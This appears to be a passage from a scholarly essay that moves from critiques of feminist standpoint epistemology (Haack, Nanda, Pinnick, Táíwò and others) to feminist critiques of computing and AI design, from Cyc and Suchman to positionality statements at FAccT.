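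A later handbook chapter by Rolin, *Philosophy of Science*, compares three ways to do this. Longino relies on criticism within a diverse community, and Intemann on standpoints that people develop together. A third group, which includes the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Sharyn Clough, would test values by their results. Clough's example is the hypothesis that cleaner surroundings have led to more allergies and asthma. She suggests that researchers look at feminist work on how adults bring up small girls and boys. If parents keep girls cleaner, for instance, researchers can compare asthma rates in girls and boys. A feminist interest would have led them to new evidence, but they would still use the rates to judge the hypothesis. Rolin also reports the philosopher Miriam Solomon's caution that such a test shows only whether a value is useful in research, and that morally bad values sometimes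 produce good science.

### Haack on politics and evidence

Susan Haack, a philosopher who admired Peirce, thought that letting any political values decide which theories to accept would corrupt inquiry. In *Knowledge and Propaganda* (1993), she agreed that biologists and social scientists had sometimes accepted poorly supported theories because they took stereotypes of men and women for granted. But she thought this was a reason to keep politics out of science, and could not see why feminists thought it justified bringing in their own.

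Some feminist critics appealed to underdetermination, arguing that if the evidence cannot decide between the "man the hunter" and "woman the gatherer" theories, scientists may as well choose the one with better political consequences. Haack replied that scientists should then suspend judgement. The stronger claim that no possible evidence could decide such questions defeats itself, because then nobody could find out which theories are good for women either. Values also cannot replace the missing evidence. It might be admirable if women had fed most prehistoric families, but that is no reason to believe that they did.

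Another argument was that scientists can never entirely exclude their values. Haack answered that nobody can make science perfect either, and we still try to improve it. She also named a mistake she saw everywhere, the "passes for" fallacy. People see that what passes for a known fact often turns out to be false or to serve somebody's interests, and they conclude that the idea of a fact is humbug. This does not follow, because we can only say that the earlier claim was false if we keep the idea of a fact.

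Haack (1995) worried that these arguments would discourage genuine inquiry. Following Peirce, she distinguished it from "sham reasoning", which aims to make a case for a conclusion fixed in advance. Finding things out is hard and frustrating, and researchers who come to believe that disinterested inquiry is impossible have an excuse to stop trying.

Wylie (2006), in *Feminism in philosophy of science*, objected that Haack had treated many different positions as one. Few feminist scientists think that politics decides what is real. They want to change the conditions women live in, so they have more to lose than most people from getting those conditions wrong. A campaigner who misjudges why women leave engineering will spend years on a programme that does not help them. This is a fair reply about motives, but it does not apply to a campaigner who has built a career on the programme and would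 prefer not to hear that it has failed.

Anderson offers a better safeguard. Rolin reports her view that values may guide research as long as they do not drive it to a predetermined conclusion. People who study women's poverty, for example, have to choose which of its many causes to examine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that conservatives are more likely to look at divorce, and feminists at women's exclusion from well-paid jobs. Both may be right that their chosen cause matters. Their values led them to it, but they need data to measure its effect, and may find that it is small. Tanesini describes this as impartiality without neutrality.

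Haack could accept most of Anderson's account, since Anderson does not use values as evidence. They would still disagree about Haack's advice to suspend judgement when the evidence is insufficient. That advice works for questions about prehistory, but a doctor who has to treat a patient today must decide how much evidence is enough. Rudner's argument applies here, because that decision depends on how serious a mistake would be.

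Her charge has more force against philosophers who go further than Anderson. According to Rolin, Matthew Brown rejects the rule that social values may influence science only if they respect basic standards of evidence. It is less clear whether Intemann goes further. She argues that when long inquiry has shown sexist or racist values to be unjustified, scientists need not take seriously the theories those values inspire. Haack also wanted to exclude "the crank, the crackpot, and the long-discredited idea", but she would exclude an idea because the evidence had gone against it, while Intemann's rule depends on the values behind it. If Solomon is right that bad values sometimes lead to good science, a journal that followed the rule strictly would reject some true findings. The rule is more useful for deciding which new projects to fund than for judging existing results.

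### Nanda on science and the oppressed

Meera Nanda, an Indian writer who trained as a biologist, objected on behalf of the people whom standpoint theorists wanted to help. In a 1997 article she described an Indian politician in difficulties whose advisers, following traditional rules about buildings, advised him to enter his office from the east. A slum stood in the way, so he had it demolished. Nanda complained that the Indian left, which had once campaigned against superstition, now struggled to object to this one because intellectuals had taught it to regard modern science as merely the local knowledge of the West.

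Nanda developed the argument in a 2003 essay on B. R. Ambedkar, who was born into a caste that others treated as untouchable, studied with Dewey in New York, and later led the drafting of India's constitution. Defenders of caste claimed that some people are impure by birth. A Dalit, as members of these castes now call themselves, can reply that human bodies do not differ in this way, and that this is true in every village, whatever the priests believe. If each culture's knowledge is valid in its own terms, the Dalit can no longer give this reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites Nanda for the related worry that praise for "feminine" ways of thinking may help to justify keeping women in their traditional roles.

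Standpoint theorists can answer that they recommend starting from the lives of the people a tradition harms, in this case the families in the slum, and that they never recommended trusting traditions as such. Haraway rejected relativism outright, and according to Wylie, most feminist scientists resist sweeping attacks on modern science. Nanda put her own argument in standpoint theorists' terms when she called modern science "the standpoint of the oppressed" in her essay's title.

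Her objection is therefore strongest against people who take "situated" to mean "true only for us". It also shows that an oppressed group may have a particular interest in findings that do not depend on who is speaking. However, biologists have not always supported the Dalits' case, as the nineteenth-century "proofs" of racial inferiority show.

### Pinnick's demand for evidence

Harding had claimed that research which starts from women's lives gives less distorted results. Cassandra Pinnick, an American philosopher of science, objected in 1994 that this is a claim about cause and effect, and that Harding had not supported it with data. In 2005 Pinnick wrote that the claim was still untested after more than twenty years, so a philosopher who cares about evidence should not accept it.

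A list of errors that feminists have found does not show that a feminist standpoint helps, just as a list of discoveries by left-handed chemists would not show that being left-handed helps in chemistry. To know whether a feminist standpoint helps, we would have to compare feminists with other researchers who had similar training and spent as much time on the same problem, and count the feminists' mistakes as well as their discoveries.

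Wylie already treats the matter as something to investigate case by case, and the examples she and her colleagues offer at least explain how a social position might help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Wylie and the philosopher Lynn Hankinson Nelson on archaeologists who paid attention to gender. These archaeologists studied nets and baskets as well as skeletal remains, and the wider range of evidence led them to re-examine established hypotheses. The encyclopedia's account shows that the new questions were worth asking, but not that only people with a feminist standpoint would have asked them, or how often such questions produce no useful results.

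Pinnick's demand also applies to her own side, because if nobody has tested whether a researcher's position makes a difference, nobody knows that it makes none. Wylie says most feminist philosophers of science do not assume that gender matters to a given piece of research, and insist only that others should not assume in advance that it doesn't. That is the more cautious view until test results come in. Social scientists have since run such tests by giving many teams the same data.

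### Which women?

Hartsock had admitted that her simplified account of women's work might make some women invisible, but other feminists thought the problem went deeper. Tanesini credits Elizabeth Spelman and bell hooks with showing that a woman cannot neatly separate her experience of being a woman from her experience of her race or sexuality. If a shop assistant is rude to a Black woman, she may be unable to tell whether it was because she is a woman, because she is Black, or both. Critics added that the theorists who described "the standpoint of women" were mostly white and middle-class, and had mistaken their own standpoint for that of all women, the same kind of mistake they accused men of making.

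The obvious remedy is to recognise several standpoints, and Toole (2020) describes how the theory grew from class and gender to include race and sexuality. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that a Black feminist standpoint still lumps together Black women who are rich and poor, straight and lesbian. If we divide it further, there is no logical place to stop, and we might end with one standpoint for each person. This objection fits Haack's (1998) view that differences between individuals matter far more than anything women supposedly have in common.

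One reply is that people can be subject to the same arrangement without experiencing it the same way. Suppose the law lets employers dismiss women who become pregnant. A lawyer with savings and a cleaner with none will suffer very differently, and they may disagree about almost everything else, but both would be better off if the law changed. Tanesini thinks early standpoint theory makes most sense as a claim about shared interests, not shared beliefs.

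Intemann and Wylie offer a way to decide when to stop dividing social groups into smaller ones. In Intemann's feminist standpoint empiricism, researchers have to find out which social positions matter to their question. If they are studying the law on dismissal, they need to distinguish women in secure jobs from women in insecure ones, but probably not Methodists from Baptists. They can stop when a further division would make no difference to the answer. Theorists who accept this still have a reason to ask cleaners as well as lawyers about that law.

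### Does shared evidence remove the difference?

Even if people start from different places, they might end up in the same one after looking at enough evidence. Bayesian statistics gives a precise form to this hope. In the Bayesian approach, a probability measures how strongly somebody believes something. The "prior" is the probability a person gives to a hypothesis before seeing a new result, and Bayes' theorem tells her how far to change it afterwards. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

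new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the result if it is false)

Suppose one researcher gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.05. They then see a result that is ten times likelier if the hypothesis is true. The first researcher's odds go from 1 to 10, which is a probability of 10/11, or 0.91. The second researcher's odds go from 1/19 to 10/19, which is a probability of 10/29, or 0.34. Further results of the same strength have these effects:

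| Results seen | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| One | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Two | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Three | 0.999 | 0.98 |

The first result widens the gap between the researchers from 0.45 to more than 0.5, because the sceptic starts further from the conclusion that the evidence supports. After the third result, they nearly agree. Statisticians say that the evidence has washed out the priors. If this always happened, a researcher's social position would affect how long it took to reach a conclusion, but not what the conclusion was. That would fit Peirce's view that inquiry eventually leads people to the same conclusion, wherever they start.

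The calculation assumes, however, that both researchers are considering the same hypotheses. Suppose they test a heart drug on men, and each compares "it works" with "it does not" without considering that it might work only in men. A good result in men is just as likely if the drug works for everyone as if it works only for men, so even a thousand such results would not distinguish the two possibilities. The researchers will come to agree, but both may be wrong about women. The calculation also requires each new result to be independent of the others. If a second trial has the same fault as the first, it should not count as another factor of ten.

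The researchers must also agree about what the evidence means. One archaeologist may think a spear in a woman's grave is ten times more likely if women hunted than if they didn't. Another, who suspects the woman was a hunter's wife, may think the spear is equally likely whether or not women hunted. The second archaeologist therefore multiplies the odds by one and stays at 0.05, however many such graves turn up.

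The two archaeologists can still begin to agree if the woman's arm bones show the kind of damage that comes from throwing, which would make the second archaeologist's explanation less likely. But somebody first has to think of examining the arms. So the argument from shared evidence is sound where people have already agreed on the possibilities and on how to read the results. Most of what Harding and Longino wanted to change happens before they reach that agreement.

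Some feminist writers find support in Bayesian probability theory. In *Situated Bayes*, Schindler, Klumbytė and Fuller (2025) suggest that the subjective version of the theory resembles Haraway's account of situated knowledge, because a prior belongs to somebody and can represent that person's experience. A statistician who states a prior discloses a starting point. They present this as a resemblance to explore, and note that Bayes' theorem is still an abstract method which people can carry from one setting to another. A prior of 0.05 also shows where a researcher started but not, for example, whether she had read forty failed studies or disliked the people who proposed the hypothesis.

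### Wu's model of who listens to whom

The researchers in the example also saw the same results. In *Epistemic Advantage on the Margin* (2023), the philosopher Jingyi Wu uses computer simulations to study what happens when researchers don't all see the same results, and one way that a marginalised group might then come to know more.

Wu's simulated agents repeatedly choose between two options, one of which is better. We can think of them as doctors with two treatments. Each doctor uses the treatment that currently seems better, sees how many patients recover, and revises her opinion based on her own results and those that other doctors report. Wu divided the agents into a dominant group and a marginalised group. Marginalised agents learn from everybody's results, but dominant agents ignore the marginalised group's results or, in another version, give them less weight than they deserve.

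The marginalised agents were more likely to settle on the better option and learned faster, partly because they had more evidence. If each group has five doctors and each doctor treats ten patients a month, a dominant doctor learns from their own group's 50 cases and a marginalised doctor from all 100. More evidence did not guarantee this result. The philosopher Kevin Zollman had found that scientists who share less information sometimes do better as a group, because they are less likely to abandon a good option together after a run of bad luck. In Wu's simulations the dominant agents shared less, but they were not the ones who benefited.

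The agents in the model are equally intelligent and observant, and none has suffered. The advantage comes entirely from who listens to whom, so standpoint theorists can explain it without appealing to special insight. The advantage also gives the dominant group a selfish reason to listen.

The model leaves out much of what standpoint theorists usually have in mind. All the agents know about the same two options and agree on what counts as success, so none of them can discover a question that others have missed. Nobody has to struggle to achieve a standpoint. The marginalised doctors have as many patients as the others and can act on what they learn, whereas a real group that others ignore may have no clinic.

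Wu's most doubtful assumption is that marginalised agents see all the dominant group's results. Haack had argued that oppressors control what information reaches the people they oppress, which would put the oppressed at a disadvantage. Wu's result should hold better for a domestic worker who overhears her employers at lunch than for a factory worker who does not see the company's accounts, and we cannot learn from a simulation which case is more common.

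### Deference, and whether oppression teaches

In a 2020 essay and his book *Elite Capture* (2022), the Georgetown philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò criticised the practice of simply taking marginalised people's word for things, which may seem right if they know more about some subjects. He noticed that well-meaning people at meetings often defer to whoever present belongs to the group under discussion, but the people at a meeting are not a fair sample of that group. A Black professor at a university seminar has probably had more money and schooling than most Black people, and those advantages helped him get into the room. Colleagues who defer to him may feel they have listened to the oppressed, even though the people with the most to say about prisons or slums are absent.

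Táíwò also argued that deference lets the person who defers avoid responsibility. It puts the burden of being right on somebody who may not want it, and who loses the benefit of honest disagreement. He preferred what he called a constructive approach, citing the example of Flint, Michigan. After the city changed its water supply in 2014, officials insisted that the water was safe. Residents who had seen and smelled it disagreed, and worked with scientists who tested it and found lead. The residents noticed the problem first, but they needed chemical tests to prove it and new pipes to solve it, which deference would not have provided.

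Standpoint theorists can accept nearly all of this, since Harding looked to marginalised lives for questions rather than answers. Still, deference is sometimes reasonable. If a dozen wheelchair users tell a hospital planner that a door is too heavy, and the planner has no time to investigate, the planner should have the door changed.

Táíwò also doubted that suffering makes people wise, since pain can make them short-sighted and self-absorbed. Others had raised this doubt before him. Uma Narayan, an Indian feminist philosopher, pointed out in the 1980s that oppressed people often lack education and the leisure to reflect. She also described a "dark side" to living in two worlds. Some people cope by suppressing one half of themselves or imitating the dominant group, and so gain no insight from the contrast. Haack added that if oppression did bring insight, the most oppressed people, some of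 them men, would have the most insight, not the well-educated Western women who had mostly made the claim.

In *Is There an Epistemic Advantage to Being Oppressed?* (2023), Lidal Dror accepts that oppressed people often understand their oppression better than others do, because they have more experience of it and stronger reasons to think about it. But Dror argues that other people can also have such experience and motivation, so being oppressed does not in principle give anyone access to truths about oppression that others cannot reach. For example, a landlord's daughter who spends ten years studying evictions may know more about them than a tenant who has been evicted once.

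Wylie had already called such advantages contingent, so she and Dror disagree less than the title of his article suggests. Privileged people could in principle learn what the oppressed know, but they may have reasons not to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus argues that dominant groups sometimes wilfully refuse to use the concepts that marginalised people have developed to describe their lives. An employer who rejects the concept of sexual harassment, for example, can stay ignorant of it for a whole career. Nagel's argument about the cockroach suggests another limit. The landlord's daughter can find out how many families the bailiffs evicted and what became of them, and still not know what it is like to be evicted.

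Recent defenders of standpoint theory have mostly agreed with the critics who object to deference. In 2024 Emily Tilton argued that the theory gives privileged people no excuse for ignorance. Someone who says he could never understand racism because he is white has misread the theory and avoided the effort of learning. Tilton and Briana Toole argued in a 2025 essay that people who habitually defer never develop the skills they would need to notice oppression for themselves. If the planner changes the door because a dozen wheelchair users complained, the patients are better off, but she will probably order the same heavy door for the next building unless she also learns how wheelchair users judge a building.

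## The critique enters computing, from 1985

From the mid-1980s, several researchers working in or alongside computing laboratories began to look for the assumptions that programmers build into software. A planner who orders a heavy door assumes that its users are strong enough to open it, and everyone who enters the building has to live with that assumption. Programmers make similar assumptions, usually where fewer people can see them. The researchers wanted to know whose knowledge went into a program and who would answer for what it did, and some drew on Haraway, Harding and Code to explain what they found.

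### Common sense written by hand

One of their main examples was Cyc, a project that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat founded in 1984. Many AI researchers were then building expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from a store of facts about one subject, such as medicine or law. These programs tended to fail without warning on questions at the edge of their subject. Keyes and Creel (2022), in *Artificial Knowing Otherwise*, imagine one that recommends doses of painkillers but has no facts about how injuries from a fall differ from injuries in a car crash. Lenat set out to fix this by writing down the ordinary facts that experts never bother to mention.

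His engineers entered these facts one at a time, as statements in a formal language. Suppose they have entered that every dog is an animal and that every animal eventually dies. If they add that Rex is a dog, the program can conclude that Rex is an animal and that he will die, although nobody typed in either conclusion. But it can conclude only what follows from its statements, so the engineers had to decide what everybody knows. They called this "consensus reality", the millions of things that people assume everyone else knows.

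One entry stated that a driver in America in the middle or late twentieth century was unlikely to get a speeding ticket for going less than five miles an hour over the limit. The engineers tagged it as "knowledge", not "belief", because they thought it was uncontroversial. In her 1998 book *Artificial Knowing*, the feminist philosopher Alison Adam disagreed, arguing that the driver's age, sex and race and the type of car may also affect the chance of a ticket. She thought the engineers, mostly white middle-class men, had mistaken their own experience for everyone's.

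A rule like this can be right on average and still mislead. Suppose nine drivers in ten have a 1% chance of a ticket when they pass a police car slightly too fast, and the tenth has an 11% chance. The average chance is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%, so an engineer who checked the rule against all drivers would find that it held. It holds even for the tenth driver, since a ticket is still unlikely at 11%. But that driver runs eleven times the risk of the others, and a program that relies on the rule will give everyone the same advice.

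These numbers are invented, and only traffic records could show how large the real difference is. If the records showed one, the engineers could add the driver and the car to the rule. The new rule would depend less on the position of the people who wrote it, so Williams and Adam could both welcome it.

The tag is harder to defend than the rule. According to Keyes and Creel, when two accounts conflicted, the engineers had to mark at least one as belief, usually the minority opinion, unless they considered the whole field inexact, as they did economics. If a driver had learned from experience that the police stopped people like her more often, the engineers would probably have marked her view as belief, and she would have had little basis for an argument.

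Cyc's builders did not claim a view from nowhere. They said that the knowledge base represented "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe", which is the kind of open statement of position that Haraway wanted. This did not much help anyone who saw only the program's conclusions, but the builders' aim was reasonable. A program that gives medical advice should contain something about roofs and cars, and many of Cyc's entries, such as the number of metres in a kilometre, do not depend on who typed them. The builders later divided the statements into "microtheories", contexts that may contradict one another. This leaves more room for disagreement, but somebody still has to decide which contexts to include and which one a program should consult.

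### The students behind Soar

Adam also examined Soar, a project of the American computer scientist Allen Newell. Its name originally stood for State, Operator and Result. A puzzle that Newell and his colleague Herbert Simon had given to volunteers illustrates these terms. Each letter in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT stands for a digit, and D is 5. The state is whatever the solver has worked out so far. An operator is a step that changes the state, such as adding the right-hand column, where 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and the solver carries 1. The result is a new state, in which the next column gives L + L + 1, so R must be odd. Soar searches for a series of steps that leads to the goal.

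Newell and Simon based this account on careful observation of people solving problems, but Adam found that these people were young male students at one American technical institute. She objected that Newell and Simon had treated this as irrelevant to how widely their theory applied. They needed more evidence before presenting it as an account of human problem-solving, although the narrow sample, like a drug trial on men, does not show that the theory fails for other people.

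Adam's second objection was that the students worked alone on rather artificial tasks and could not ask anyone for help. A parent who needs someone to look after a sick child tomorrow solves the problem largely by knowing whom to call. Newell and Simon would have missed this even if they had tested a thousand women in the same way, because the experiment's design assumed that people solve problems alone. Harding had warned that repeating an experiment would not expose assumptions in its design.

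Adam wanted to build programs as well as criticise them. She proposed one to advise injured people who were considering legal action. Existing legal programs predicted whether a case would succeed. Hers would show users past cases that resembled their own and let them decide whether to proceed, because a woman who already distrusted the courts might take a discouraging prediction as final. She also proposed a language program based on how women repair misunderstandings in conversation. Adam admitted that her model described white, middle-class, Anglo-American women and would probably not even fit Jewish speakers in New York.

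### What the knowledge engineers left out

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years in laboratories studying the people who built expert systems. These "knowledge engineers" interviewed a specialist, such as a doctor, and turned the answers into rules. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, recalls Forsythe's conclusion that the AI researchers' idea of knowledge "deletes the social", because it favours expertise that people can codify over what they know about one another and their circumstances. A doctor asked how she diagnoses headaches can list the symptoms she looks for, but she may not think to mention that she phones a colleague when she is unsure, or notices when a husband answers every question for his wife.

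Forsythe found the same omission in how the engineers described their own jobs. They counted programming as real work and tended to leave out the meetings, teaching and phone calls that took up much of the day. She also joined a project to build a program that would explain migraine to patients. Anthropologists on the team asked patients what they wanted to know, but the program mostly explained what doctors thought patients ought to know.

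Every program has to leave something out, and rules about symptoms are useful even without the phone calls. But the engineers could choose reasonably what to omit only if they had noticed it. Forsythe closely observed a small number of laboratories, and her evidence suggests that engineers there often left things out without noticing them.

### Suchman's three positions for designers

Lucy Suchman, another anthropologist, worked for twenty years at Xerox, the photocopier company. In the early 1980s she filmed two eminent computer scientists, one of them Newell, struggling to use one of its new copiers. Her colleagues then built a help system that guessed what people were trying to do from the buttons they pressed and the covers they opened. Suchman filmed pairs of beginners using it and described the results in a report that Xerox issued in 1985. The machine had no access to the beginners'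 puzzled conversation. When a pair misunderstood an instruction, the machine often went on to the next step of the plan the designers had imagined.

Suchman (2000), in *Located Accountabilities in Technology Production*, described three positions that a designer can take, and called the first "design from nowhere". Professionals who could be anywhere define a problem in a way that makes them indispensable, and deliver a solution to users who could also be anywhere. This happens partly because a manufacturer that wants to sell a computer system as a commodity needs a finished object that it can separate from its makers and ship in bulk to strangers. For a similar reason, nineteenth-century scientists had wanted observations that could travel. But computer systems need continual support and redesign, and Suchman thought this helped to explain why there were so many resellers and "systems integrators"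 between the manufacturers and their customers.

She says little about the benefits of mass production. A word processor is cheap because millions of people use the same one, and no company could afford to study every office that buys it. She objects that designers who see themselves as the creators of objects lose sight of everyone else whose work makes the objects usable, which makes it impossible to say who is responsible for what.

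In "detached intimacy", designers are deeply involved with their profession and employer but cut off from the people who use what they make. Suchman drew on Ina Wagner, who described how technical communities select the parts of reality they can handle and work in laboratories or on screens that keep practical difficulties at a distance. Suchman also cited Gideon Kunda's study of a high-technology company that encouraged engineers to adopt its goals as their own. Such engineers may have a strong sense of responsibility, but towards the firm rather than users.

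Suchman recommended a third position, "located accountability". Haraway had wanted people to be answerable for what they learn how to see, and Suchman added "what we learn how to build". In her view, designers should work out their place among the many people who make, sell, adapt and use a system, and take responsibility for their part while accepting that they do not control the rest. In a large company no single person is responsible for the final product, which can become an excuse. Adam had faced the same problem in considering an oil spill, and thought the members of a failed system should take responsibility together.

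In one of Suchman's projects at Xerox, her team studied a large law firm. The firm's "litigation support" staff coded thousands of documents for each case, which the lawyers described as mindless labour that the firm could automate or send elsewhere. The staff worked on a lower floor that the lawyers seldom visited. There the researchers found temporary workers making careful judgements about how to classify each document, under a supervisor who thought the lawyers did not know how to use the resulting database. The lawyers' own work also included a good deal of tedium. The team and the supervisor began to design a system that would automate the dull parts of the coding and leave the judgements to the staff.

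The firm's director of technology told the researchers in confidence that senior managers were thinking of closing the coding operation and sending the documents to the Philippines. He asked them not to tell the supervisor. They kept the secret, but went over with her what they planned to tell the managers, and then explained to the managers how much judgement the coding required. The staff cut some costs by coding directly into the database, and showed that outside firms could not do accurate work for much less. When the project ended, with a prototype, the staff's jobs seemed safe, though Suchman claimed only to have helped with this.

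The example supports her view that designers should visit the people whose work they intend to change, because the lawyers' description would have led the designers to automate the wrong things. It also shows a gap in located accountability. The researchers knew they stood between a manager who had let them in and a supervisor whose job was at risk, but they could not tell from this whom to answer to first.

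### Agre's critical technical practice

Philip Agre, who trained as an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that a program's viewpoint could be an engineering choice. Many programs of the 1980s represented the world as if from above, with a name and a location for every object. Agre and David Chapman wrote a program to play a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. It used descriptions such as "the bee that is chasing me", which pick out different bees at different moments, instead of giving each bee a permanent name. The program could therefore react quickly without a complete map. This approach works well when the right action depends on what is nearby, but poorly for planning a long journey.

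In a 1997 essay, Agre proposed a "critical technical practice", in which a researcher has "one foot planted in the craft work of design" and the other in critique. When AI projects keep running into the same problem, he thought, researchers should look for the cause in their own concepts. "Planning", for example, had a narrow technical meaning (constructing a series of steps before acting) and an everyday meaning that covers almost anything people do on purpose. Researchers who moved between the two could see nearly all behaviour as evidence for their technique. Agre needed years to notice such things, because his training had taught him to read even philosophy as if it were a specification for a machine.

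Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026), three American graduate students, describe in *Abstracted Away* how hard this position still is to hold. They start from abstraction, the habit of leaving out some details and emphasising others, which every programmer needs. A programmer who uses a function to sort a list, for example, does not have to think about how the function works. *Abstracted Away* calls abstraction "grounded" if people choose the details with its purpose and setting in mind, and "ungrounded" if they drop details that the purpose requires or that protect somebody from harm.

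Their main example is an assignment in an introductory data science course. The students had to delete patients whose data lay too far from the norm, then predict insurance risk from the remaining medical records. In a discussion question, they had to consider who these patients were and how the deletion might harm them. They still had to delete the patients, because a program marked the work. The three realised that they belonged to some of the groups they were removing.

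Whether such a deletion is right depends on why the record is unusual. A recorded age of 430 is a typing error, but a patient with a rare disease is someone the insurer will also have to assess. Distance from the average is not enough to tell the two apart. If the teachers also tested the model only on records cleaned this way, its score would not measure how badly it did for the people left out.

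Raman and coauthors think the same habit affects how researchers treat each other. When they asked whether some computer vision research should go ahead, given its military uses, colleagues advised them to build more ethical versions, and some warned them against becoming merely "the ethics person". Their evidence is sixteen hours of recorded discussion among themselves, which cannot show how common such treatment is. They offer it as a way for others to interpret their own experience, not as a general theory. The discussions still suggest why few people attempt what Agre recommended, since a student who questions a field's purpose may lose credit for technical work in it.

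### From the typical user to the person at the table

Designers who never meet their users may picture somebody like themselves. The Dutch scholar Nelly Oudshoorn and two colleagues studied this habit, known as the "I-methodology", in a 2004 article. One of their cases was Amsterdam's Digital City, a 1990s project to bring the internet to everyone in the city. Its designers, mostly men who enjoyed experimenting with computers, had no particular group of users in mind, so they relied on their own tastes and skills and in effect designed for themselves. The method can work when the designers are typical users, as when programmers write tools for other programmers.

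Shaowen Bardzell turned such criticisms into a programme for human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. In a 2010 paper, "Feminist HCI", she argued that feminism could help to generate designs as well as criticise them, and proposed six qualities to aim for: pluralism, participation, advocacy, ecology, embodiment and self-disclosure. Self-disclosure, which is closest to Haraway's ideas, means that a system shows users what it assumes about them. For example, a shop's website might tell a customer, "We are showing you prams because you bought a maternity dress," and the customer could correct the assumption if the dress was a present. Advocacy is more awkward, because designers who work for social change may impose their own idea of it on people who want something else.

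The "design justice" movement goes further and asks that the people a design affects lead the work. Sasha Costanza-Chock, who set out its principles in a 2020 book, begins with the body scanners at American airports. An officer had to press a button for male or female, and the software then compared the passenger with a standard for that sex, so it often flagged transgender passengers as suspicious. The security agency has since introduced software that does not need the button. One transgender colleague might have predicted the problem, but for affected people to lead the work, somebody has to decide who speaks for them. Táíwò pointed out that those who get to take part may be unlike the rest of the group.

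Other researchers have tried to teach designers to examine their own position. *Feminist epistemology for machine learning systems design* (Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude, 2023) describes workshops in which participants asked which communities they felt accountable to, and then wrote about a planned system from several people's points of view. The participants were designing imaginary systems, so the workshops do not show whether such exercises would change a product that a company has promised to deliver by a deadline.

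In *Race and Gender* (2020), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru made the strongest claim about designers' identity: "Who creates the technology determines whose values are embedded in it." She asked whether an industry less dominated by straight, cisgender men would have built software that guesses people's gender from their faces. She also asked what tools the courts would use if people wrongly accused by the police had designed them. She criticised Stanford University for launching an AI institute whose stated mission was that AI's creators should "represent the world", when none of the 121 professors first listed on its website was Black.

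In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had written "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, because the site's software had translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". Gebru found it hard to imagine this mistake happening if Palestinians and other Arabic speakers had dominated translation research. She may be right, since researchers are likely to notice errors in a language they speak. But she also identified causes that a different team would not have removed. The police watched Palestinians more closely than other people, and no officer read the original post before the arrest. Stereotypes of Arabs in the texts used to train such software may also have made this error more likely.

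A hiring program that Amazon abandoned raises another difficulty for the word "determines". According to Gebru's account of a Reuters report, the program marked down applications that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club. Gebru explains that this can happen when a company trains a program on its past decisions. If the company has hired and promoted few women, the program will favour men, the company will hire more of them, and their careers will become the next set of training data. No programmer has to intend this, though a varied team might be quicker to suspect it, as were the two Black women who tested face-analysis software by both sex and skin type. But a system's values also come from its data, funders and buyers, as Gebru recognises when she asks what AI would look like if health agencies paid for more of it and the military for less.

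### Declaring one's position

Asking researchers to describe themselves is easier than changing who does the research. A positionality statement is a short passage in which authors explain how their background may have affected their work. In 2024, the organisers of FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing, recommended such statements, and many more authors began to include them.

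Supporters of positionality statements see them as a form of honesty. *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* (2022) argues that researchers' experiences and beliefs influence which methods they choose and how they interpret their data, so readers may want to know, for instance, whether the researchers belong to the community they studied. *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines* (2025) says that writing a statement gives researchers a chance to consider how well they can interpret experiences they have not had, though it is only one part of a larger process. Wonkhe's *Positionality statements are relevant for all research* extends the case to quantitative research, where authors also make choices that a table of results does not show.

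In *Positionality and Its Problems*, Savolainen and colleagues (2023) object that nobody can write a credible positionality statement, because an author's position also limits how well she can describe it. They add that science does not need such statements to reduce bias. The first objection is sound for hidden assumptions, which Longino thought individuals were bad at finding in themselves, and for influences an author may not recognize, such as how her childhood affects her reading of an interview. It is much weaker for plain facts that she does know, such as who pays her salary.

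Some critics of positionality statements share the political aims of those who recommend them. Gani and Khan (2024), in *Positionality statements as a function of coloniality*, worry that scholars who confess their privilege may reinforce the hierarchy that gives it to them. For example, a professor who announces that she writes as a privileged Westerner reminds readers of her rank without giving any of it up. *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* warns that disclosure may particularly harm marginalised researchers, and suggests that a statement need not mention identity at all.

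Published positionality statements give the critics some support. Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas (2025), in *Disclosure without Engagement*, examined every positionality statement at FAccT from 2018 to 2024. Some were thoughtful, but many authors listed aspects of their identity without discussing how these had affected the research. Few considered the influence of working for a technology company, and some cited their identity to excuse their choices of method. Readers who learn only that an author is, say, a Hispanic woman may fill in the rest from stereotypes. Singh, Dechant and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Positionality in HCI*, reviewed eleven years of papers from the main HCI conference and surveyed 75 researchers, and found that people often regarded the statements as a box to tick. They concluded that statements can be valuable but should not count as a mark of rigour.

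A positionality statement is most useful when it gives readers something specific to check. If it says "We all work for the company whose software we tested", readers can look at how the authors chose their tests. If it says "none of us reads Arabic", they can ask who checked the translations. In its guide for the 2027 conference, ACM FAccT (2026) lists the statement as optional, and tells authors to leave it out of the version that anonymous reviewers read if it might reveal the authors' identities. Every author must, however, declare whether they used generative AI to write the paper.

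### Representation without control

By 2016, when Cyc was ready for commercial use, most AI researchers had turned to machine learning, in which a program finds statistical patterns in large collections of data. Nobody has to type in rules about things like speeding tickets, but the data often come from websites that some groups use and write for more than others. An obvious remedy is to collect data about more kinds of people.

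Keyes and Creel argue that this remedy does not change who has control. When critics showed that face recognition worked badly for some groups, technology companies used the finding as a reason to collect more varied faces. The software may then make fewer mistakes with those groups, but their members become easier to watch and still have no say in who watches them. Technical protections for privacy have a similar limit. In one method, engineers slightly alter the data so that nobody can tell from the results whether a particular person is included. This protects the person from outsiders, but the company still holds all the data and decides how to analyze it.

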